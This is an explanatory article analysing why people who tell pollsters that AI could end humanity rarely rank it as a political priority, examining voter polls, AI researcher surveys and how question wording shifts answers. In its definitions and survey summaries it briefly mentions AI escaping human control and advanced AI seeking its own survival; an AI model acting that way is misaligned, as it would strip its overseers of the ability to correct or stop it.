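# Stated Concern about AI Catastrophe and Its Low Priority in Politics and Daily Life

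## What is the gap between stated concern and action, and what could explain it?

In surveys, many people, including artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, say that AI has a real chance of causing human extinction. Few of them appear to vote, choose careers or save money as if they believed this. Social scientists call this an attitude-behaviour gap, meaning a difference between what people say they value or fear and what they do.

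The US online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and published the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of these voters, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title are those who said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

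That last figure shows how the two answers are related. Of every 100 voters, 27 think extinction is likely, and 25 of those leave AI out of their top two issues, so 2 include it. Six voters in all include it, so the other 4 come from the 73 who do not think extinction is likely. AI is therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of the first group (2 in 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Knowing that a voter expects AI to end the human race barely helps predict whether that voter treats AI as a leading issue.

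The inputs are rounded to whole percentages, so the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. The share who listed AI could therefore be between 4% and 11% among voters who think extinction likely, and between 3% and 7% among everyone else, before allowing for sampling error. These ranges overlap, so little can be concluded from the difference between 7% and 5%. Even allowing for rounding, roughly nine in ten or more of the voters who called extinction likely left AI off their list.

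The "don't care" in the headline is stronger than the numbers support, because a voter who would have ranked AI third gives the same top-two list as one who never thinks about AI. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, offers the milder explanation that the danger "stays theoretical" for as long as voters do not see its effects in their own lives. That may well be right, but "theoretical" could describe a belief that people hold but have set aside, or one that they hardly hold. If the 25% believe what they said, a bad enough event could turn them into a voting bloc, but if most of them made up an answer when asked, such an event would have no existing concern to build on.

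### Concern, salience, importance and behaviour

Stated concern is what a person tells a survey about how worried they are or how likely they think an outcome is. Worry and likelihood are different things. People who follow the AI debate informally call a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe their P(doom), and someone can have a P(doom) of 15% without worrying much about it.

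A 2023 statement shows how far apart stated concern and action can be. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, announced a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. According to the preamble, quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) by the German broadcaster DW, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and CAIS kept the statement short to overcome that difficulty. But the short statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts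 the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it sincerely.

Pollsters have since reused the wording. A few days after the release, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put the statement to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it. From the same poll it estimated that 68% worried in their daily lives "only a little bit", or not at all, about the negative effects of AI. These cannot be two separate camps. The shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults must have agreed that the risk of extinction deserves global priority and also have worried about AI very little. (Both figures come from a statistical model of the population, so the 27% is approximate.)

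Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. The natural way to measure it is with an open question, which people answer in their own words, rather than a closed one, which offers a list or a scale. In *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis asked 10,492 people to name the country's single most important problem without suggesting any topics, and the economy and inflation ranked first. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that an economic crisis can push immigration out of voters' minds for a time, and a summer of wildfires can do the same to crime, even when nothing has resolved the earlier worry.

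Issue importance is the weight a person gives an issue against others, for instance when deciding how to vote. It is easy to confuse with salience, and the usual survey question invites the confusion. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the difference with a standard model of how voters judge a politician:

$$U_i = a + B\sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^x + u_i$$

Here $U_i$ is how well voter $i$ thinks of, say, the president. $S_{ij}$ is the voter's own position on issue $j$ and $Q_j$ is the president's, so the term between the bars is the distance between them. $B$ is negative because support falls as distance grows, and the exponent $x$ allows the loss of support to grow faster than the distance. $a$ is a constant and $u_i$ is everything else. The weights $b_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each voter and represent how important each issue is to them. An issue is a *problem*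 to the extent that the voter is not getting what they want on it. How important a problem it is equals the weight times the distance, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that $x$ is 1 and a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.3 and AI a weight of 0.2. The economy is 4 units away from where the voter wants it, and AI policy is 5 units away. The products are 1.2 for the economy and 1.0 for AI, so the voter names the economy. If the economy improves to 3 units away, its product drops to 0.9 and the voter names AI, although neither AI nor the voter's opinion of it has changed. Wlezien found a similar pattern in Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, where mentions of the economy rose as economic indicators worsened. Asking about the "most important issue" instead of the "most important problem" doesn't help much. Jennings and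 Wlezien compared the two questions in British data, found the answers strikingly similar, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

A low rank for AI is weak evidence that people consider it unimportant, because they may just be more worried about other problems, such as grocery prices. AI can also become more important to people while still ranking low. In a poll that Gizmodo reported, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

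Concern may also be latent, meaning that people report it when asked but it does not yet affect what they do. A week after The Argument's poll, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 56% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue than it is today. But people can expect AI to matter more in national politics without planning to change their own vote. Calling the concern "latent" also assumes that it is real and will affect behavior when an occasion arises, as a campaigner would hope.

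Surveys can measure behaviour only indirectly, and The Argument's poll does not measure it at all. Calling AI a top issue is also a survey answer, so the gap in that poll is between two things people said. Even people who rate an issue as important may not vote on it. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels examined questions from the 1979 and 1980 US election surveys that let respondents say how important each issue was to them personally. They found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they called important when choosing a candidate, although in theory they should.

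### Four explanations

The first possible explanation is that people believe in the danger but avoid thinking about it. Psychologists use the term "information avoidance" for choosing not to learn or think about something because it would be unpleasant, even though the information is free. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, using terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing outlook and dismiss the message. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst with every demographic group. They write as advocates who want to mobilise the public, and their result does not show that fear was the cause, because a message about extinction would also do badly if people found it far-fetched or remote from their lives. The paper also lists two barriers that do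 not depend on fear, a poor feel for exponential growth and a lack of personal experience to relate the danger to.

Another possible explanation is that people do have a belief about AI risk but misreport it in surveys, because a wrong answer has no consequences for them. A voter who privately thinks extinction is very improbable may still call it likely to show dislike of technology companies. Survey researchers call this an expressive answer, meaning one that signals a feeling or loyalty instead of reporting what the person thinks is true. If this explanation is right, much of the gap is an illusion, since the voter's low ranking of AI fits the private belief fairly well.

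Some respondents may also have had no opinion to misreport. Many people have not considered whether AI will end humanity, but they answer anyway when an interviewer asks. An answer made up on the spot by someone with no opinion is a nonattitude. A fifty-fifty answer, meaning a reply of 50% that stands for "I don't know" rather than a probability of one half, is often a nonattitude too. There is no reason to expect people to act on a view they formed only when asked and may not hold after the interview.

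Finally, a person can sincerely believe that extinction is likely and reasonably give it low priority. They may think the danger is decades away, see no candidate who would act on it, or have more urgent problems, such as paying rent. Some respondents gave similar reasons in a second survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 36% mentioned other priorities, often climate change, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later." These comments show which reasons people give for delay. They don't show how many people who believe extinction is likely rely on those reasons, because these respondents had rejected the statement and many doubted the danger itself.

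Each explanation implies a different result when pollsters vary the question or when the world changes. The table lists these expected results, which are inferred from the explanations rather than drawn from findings.

| Explanation | Change of answer format | Same person asked again | Reminder of the danger | Shocking event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Little change: the belief is there to report | Similar answer | Person turns away; priority rises briefly or not at all | Priority jumps if the event is impossible to ignore; otherwise more avoidance |
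| Cheap answers | Large change, above all when accuracy earns a reward | Similar answer while the motive for misreporting lasts | Perhaps a stronger answer, but no new action | Priority rises only if the private belief changes |
| Beliefs never held | Large change, in whatever direction the options suggest | Answer often differs | Answer follows the reminder, then drifts | Many people form a view for the first time, in either direction |
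| Sincere belief, low priority | Little change | Similar answer | Little change: the person has already weighed the danger | Priority rises if the danger now looks nearer or easier to reduce |

Comparing answers across different answer formats is the best way to separate two of the explanations, answers given with little effort and missing beliefs, from the other two. Pollsters know that the format can affect the answers. YouGov at one point reworked its extinction question to list eight other possible causes beside AI and to let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, so that respondents did not have to take the threat for granted. Some change between formats is still consistent with a real belief, since a person with a sincere but vague belief might say 10% on one scale and 20% on another.

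Asking the same people twice should help show whether they lack a belief or are misreporting one. Rethink Priorities estimated that 71% worried little or not at all in April 2023 and 68% in June, but polls of this sort survey a new sample each time, and a steady average is compatible with thousands of individuals changing their answers in both directions. Reminders help distinguish avoidance from sincere low priority, because someone who avoids the subject closes the article, while someone who has weighed it can read to the end and carry on as before.

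Of the four tests, shocks are probably the least decisive, because every row of the table allows for a jump. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but by his account it was hard to tell from them how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had done it. The same thing could happen whether the public had a real but latent concern all along or had given the matter little thought until then. Priority can also apparently change while stated concern does not, so it matters which one is measured after a shock. In Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026), 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, yet Reuters describes AI as having become a significant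 campaign issue.

The four explanations overlap. A reflective belief is one that a person accepts as true but does not use when drawing everyday conclusions or deciding what to do. It falls between a belief never held and a sincere belief of low priority, and how to classify it depends on how much a belief must affect reasoning and action before it counts as held. Different explanations may also apply to different people. The 25% in The Argument's poll may include some voters who find the subject too distressing to think about, some who were venting at Silicon Valley, some who were guessing, and some who meant their answer but had more pressing concerns, such as a mortgage. People can also move between these groups. For example, a voter who made up an answer in June may have read enough by October to believe it.

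## What do AI researchers say about the chance of extinction?

Most voters have had little reason to estimate the chance that AI will end humanity. AI researchers at least know the technology, so their estimates should be more than guesses. The main evidence on their views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016.

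AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and announced the results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The study came out in September 2026 and is described in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

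The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures cover both extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher who answered 10% could think humans were more likely to lose power permanently than to go extinct.

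### Earlier surveys and the effect of wording

The original 2016 survey had 352 respondents and found a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median was again 5% in 2022, when 738 researchers took part. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another team had found 2% with a similar question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023, 15% of those contacted. The table gives the results for each wording of the question. HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

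| What the question named | 2022: mean, median (answers) | 2023: mean, median (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| The same, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |
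| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, such as extinction | 14%, 5% (559) | 9%, 5% (2,704) |

Researchers gave higher numbers when the question mentioned inability to control AI. This is odd, because any catastrophe that happens through loss of control is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. For anyone whose answers are consistent,

$$P(\text{catastrophe through loss of control}) \le P(\text{catastrophe through any AI advance}).$$

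Each person saw only one of the extinction questions, so no individual broke this rule. But the groups were large, and the 3.2-point difference between their 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably gives people a story to imagine, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of one. Some may also have read the question that named a cause as "if humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher answer.

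The mean for the 100-year version is only slightly lower than the mean for the version with no time limit, which suggests that researchers place most of the risk within the next century.

Unlike the other questions, the "extremely bad" question asked researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. It produced the lowest mean in 2023, even though researchers were asked to assume that HLMI would exist and the question covered bad outcomes other than extinction. The format may have lowered the estimates, because any probability given to disaster had to be taken from another outcome.

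AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that the result is robust because all four questions had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This reasonably supports the claim that the typical respondent gives at least 5%, but it doesn't settle whether the typical answer is 5% or 10%, and changing the wording alone moved the median between the two.

The main question's median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, which makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the extinction question, already gave 10% or more. The combined mean for that year's three extinction questions was about 16.6%, compared with 18.2% in the later survey. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so part of the increase may come from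 a change in who replied.

### How far researchers disagree

The mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers give very high estimates. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the December 2024 answers were at or below 1%, half were at or below 10%, and three-quarters were at or below 25%. If everyone in the lower three quarters had given the highest answer their quarter allowed, they would account for only 9 points of the 18-point mean, so the top quarter must have averaged at least 37%. If they had all given the lowest answer allowed, the top quarter would have averaged about 62%, which is the most it could have averaged.

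One large group of AI researchers considers catastrophe very improbable, and another puts its probability at about 50% or not far below. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% figure was the median answer, and researchers do not share a common view.

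Hanania concludes that "the field can't agree on anything." One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since the sensible aim in either case is to make the chance far smaller. The reader has a point, but it applies less to researchers who put the chance close to zero.

### What researchers know about the arguments for danger

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind these numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied (about 10%). Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom were recruited through a safety fellowship. Participants rated how well they knew technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short texts (three warnings about technology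 and one ordinary news article) and rated the statements again.

Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if every safety researcher in the sample agreed, about 75% of the other participants must have agreed too. But 43% of participants also agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want colleagues to take it seriously. In addition, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. The 77% is therefore weak evidence of how worried participants were.

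Many participants did not know the arguments well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, which does not fit his table.) Just 2% knew as little about logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

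The participants least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic ideas better, but concern could instead lead to familiarity, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Researchers can be experts in building AI systems without having thought much about extinction before a survey asks them for a probability.

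### Where extinction ranks among researchers' concerns

Researchers want more work on AI safety. In 2016, 47% said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, and a later survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68%. The AI Impacts figures were 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT. Researchers were not asked what they would give up to pay for this work, so it was easy to say yes.

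In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about the alignment problem, summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet Grace and colleagues report that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Voters show a similar gap between concern and priority, though the researchers may believe that useful work on alignment has to wait for more advanced systems.

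When AI Impacts asks about harms over the next thirty years, more researchers express concern about misinformation than about AI escaping control. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said so of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and rising inequality, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Because the question does not separate how bad a harm would be from how likely it is, and deepfakes already exist, these answers do not show that researchers consider deepfakes worse than extinction.

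In a separate study cited by Portfolio, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The samples differ, but the same person could give extinction a 10% chance and still name something else when asked what worries them most.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a broader panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Their priorities were similarly mixed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the experts chose their top three concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation and influence. No risk came close to a majority. The experts also judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause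 a catastrophe by 2030, but the study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so those figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction.

Not every researcher who thinks the danger is high wants a slowdown. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but they also asked different questions, the first about optimism and the second about policy.

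### Whether worried researchers are more likely to reply

About nine in ten of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey did not answer it. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the previous survey, and would probably have given lower numbers if they had.

The team looked for this kind of bias. In the 2025 journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that authors from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to authors from the original two. According to the preprint, low response rates are normal for large expert surveys, with around 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited.

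These checks make a badly skewed sample less likely, but they cannot rule out the commenter's objection. Worried people could be more likely to reply within every group, and the groups' overall response rates would still look similar. According to the preprint, participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. If those people are also more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI, the averages will be too high.

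A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and suppose that such researchers are $r$ times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share $p$ among all those invited is then

$$p = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}.$$

With $s$ at 51%, the true share would be about 34% if worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, and about 26% if they were three times as likely. Even in the second case, about a quarter of the field would give catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance.

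Other answers suggest the surveys did not mainly attract campaigners. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

The AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on. Interviews with company staff cannot easily make up for this. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mostly people with something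 to say.

### Opinions and forecasts

Even a perfect sample would measure only what researchers think. Nobody can test their forecasts of human extinction by checking whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. AI Impacts cautions that its respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast poorly in their own fields. The average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate, but only if some guesses are too high and others too low.

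Researchers' answers about timing give reason to doubt their forecasts. In December 2024, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 56-year difference is hard to justify, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain it. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For extinction, a Forecasting Research Institute tournament mentioned by IDM produced an estimate of about 3% this century. This is well below researchers' 2023 mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years, although the question researchers answered also covered disempowerment.

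The surveys are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers say there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, but they don't reliably show how large that chance is. The accuracy of the forecasts matters little for judging whether researchers act on their beliefs, though, because someone who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of extinction has as much reason to act on it if the estimate is wrong as if it is right.

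## What does the public say, and where does it rank AI among political issues?

AI Impacts asked researchers for a percentage, but pollsters usually ask the public to choose between phrases such as "somewhat concerned" or "very likely", so their results aren't directly comparable with the researchers' median of 10%. The polls do show roughly how common worry about extinction is, whether it has grown, and how it compares with other worries.

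### Concern about extinction since 2023

The best evidence of change over time comes from YouGov, a polling company that has asked the same question several times. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Respondents had just answered a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made them more worried. But the following week YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about extinction before the pause, and the total was again 46%.

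Concern was no higher two years later. YouGov (2025) found that 37% were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so its result is not clearly different from the 2023 result. If the March sample was of similar size, the 6-point rise from March to June is about the most that sampling error would be likely to produce.

In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so in principle no more than 41% should be concerned about AI ending the human race. But naming a specific cause can raise people's answers, as it did with the researchers. In April 2023, for example, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI.

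Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found a higher figure when it asked 1,770 US adults in October 2025 whether various predictions about AI would come true "at some point in the future". Twenty percent said it was very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 34% said somewhat likely, for a total of 53% after rounding. The October question was about likelihood, not concern, so the result doesn't show that concern rose by 10 points after June. The two can differ. In April 2023, 62% told YouGov that an act of God was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. The October results also contain no "not sure" answers, so people without a view may have been counted on one side or the other.

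Other answers in the October poll suggest that many people used the word "likely" loosely. Sixty-one percent said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said it was likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely. Similarly, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least one person in twenty held the first view without the second. These answers are compatible if "somewhat likely" means a chance well below one half, but then some of the 53% do not expect AI to destroy humanity.

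Far fewer people call extinction from AI likely when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 9% of US adults thought it was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When YouGov asked that month without a deadline, 44% called it likely.

The highest figures come from asking people whether they agree with a statement. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, while 7% disagreed. This statement combines a claim about danger with a request for action, and voters could agree with it without ranking AI above any other issue.

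The table groups the results by type of question. A change over time is meaningful only between rows with the same wording.

| Type of question | Subject | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned | AI ending the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | AI ending the human race | YouGov, March 2025 | 37% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | AI ending the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
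| Very or somewhat concerned | "A technology" ending the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Very or somewhat likely | AI ending the human race, no deadline | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Very or somewhat likely | AI destroying humanity, no deadline | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| At least moderately likely | Extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
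| At least moderately likely | Extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| Agree | Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 59% |
| Agree | Loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should ensure is addressed | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% |

Concern about AI in general doesn't reliably indicate concern about extinction, because each tends to be more common in different groups. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But in April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Frequent users of AI were also more worried about extinction than people who never used it (63% against 37%). Yet in June 2025,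 51% of those who used AI at least weekly thought it would be good for society, about twice the share among all Americans.

### AI among possible causes of extinction

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI could end humanity. AI ranked fifth of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

Pollsters have also asked people to choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list of eleven. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, an asteroid 22%, and robots or AI 16%. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice and estimated that 42% of the public would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI, which ranked behind the four other specific threats listed. AI was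 fifth in all three polls, although its share fell from 46% to 16% to 4% as the format became more restrictive.

A list also reminds people of AI. To find out how many would think of it unaided, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked people to write down the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Each survey covered 300 US adults recruited online through Prolific. Answers that mentioned AI, robots or computers counted as naming AI, but "technology" was considered too vague. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey.

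The overall rise is too large to be chance, though the step from 12% to 15% could be. The level is less certain because people who sign up for online studies may hear more about AI than the general public does. The Observatory's write-up also calls the method rough because some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. One reader objected that a person can know about the danger from AI and still consider three other threats more likely. Conversely, someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still rank AI third.

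The Observatory prefers this open question to asking for a probability. When it did ask for one, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk. The open question does not mention AI, but it does mention extinction, which few people are likely to have in mind when they think about politics.

### AI among political issues

AI ranks much lower as a political issue than as an extinction risk. The ranking mentioned earlier (29th of 39 issues, but rising fastest) comes from *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 presentation by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests which messages increase support for Democrats. The slide does not explain how the firm measured importance. The ranking also doesn't show how far AI is behind the issues above it, and an issue near the bottom has plenty of room to rise.

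AI scores even lower when the question is open-ended. From 15 to 18 June 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to name the most important political issue "in just a few words". The economy came first with 34%, followed by politics with 12%. Climate had its own category with 1%, but AI did not. AI could account for at most the 6% marked "other", and its share was probably 1% or less, since a more common answer would presumably have had its own category.

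Gallup (2026) provides a check with a better sample, telephoning randomly selected adults each month to ask for the most important problem facing the country. In June 2026, 36% named an economic problem and 26% named the government or poor leadership. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". People could name more than one problem, and the June answers add up to 137%, so a one-answer limit does not explain AI's low share. The category never exceeded 1% in Gallup's figures going back to November 2025.

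Climate change, like AI, is a threat that many people fear but few name as a top problem. About half of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about climate change ending humanity, but in June 2026 only 1% told Gallup that the environment, pollution or climate change was the country's most important problem.

AI may be gaining political importance more because of concern about jobs than concern about extinction. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Blue Rose found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. YouGov has found no comparable increase on its extinction question, but its latest result with the original wording is from June 2025, before most of the period in which Quinnipiac found a change.

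Blue Rose's job questions also show why high concern is hard to interpret. Fifty-six percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned when the question gave no cause for the job loss. As with extinction, mentioning AI seems to have prompted some of the concern.

### Why the measures disagree

In April 2023, pollsters asked Americans about AI and extinction in four ways. Forty-six percent were concerned about extinction by AI, 44% called it likely, 12% named AI when asked for the three most likely causes of extinction without being given a list, and 4% chose AI from a list as the single most likely cause. The samples differed, but opinion is unlikely to have differed between them by that much, so most of the variation must come from the questions.

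Suppose that $c_j$ is a number for how strongly a person feels about issue $j$. Each format then counts the person under a different condition:

- A rating question counts them if $c_{\text{AI}} \ge t$, where $t$ is the level at which they would call themselves "somewhat concerned" or an issue "important".
- A pick-one list counts them if $c_{\text{AI}} > c_j$ for every other issue $j$ on the list.
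- An open question that asks for one answer counts them if AI comes to mind at all and $c_{\text{AI}} > c_j$ for every other issue that comes to mind.

In an invented example, 100 voters all score their concern about prices at 9, healthcare at 8 and AI at 7, and call themselves concerned about anything above 5. All of them would say they are concerned about AI if a poll asked them to rate each issue, and all would include it if they could pick three issues. None would name AI if they had to pick one issue from a list or answer an open question, even though their opinions are the same in every case.

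Shares on a pick-one list also have to add up to 100%, so with 39 issues the average is about 2.6%. Separate ratings have no such limit, since people can be concerned about everything. In April 2023, one in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine of YouGov's extinction threats, including an alien invasion. So when a pollster ranks issues by separate importance ratings, an issue can come 29th even if most people call it important.

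When people choose from a list, the share who pick AI also depends on what they think of the other options. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. The groups were small enough for chance to explain part of the difference, but Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in 2023, with 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picking AI. Republicans may be more afraid of AI. Or some Democrats may have picked climate change when they would otherwise have picked AI, since 56% of Democrats chose climate change and only 12% of Republicans did. Lists alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

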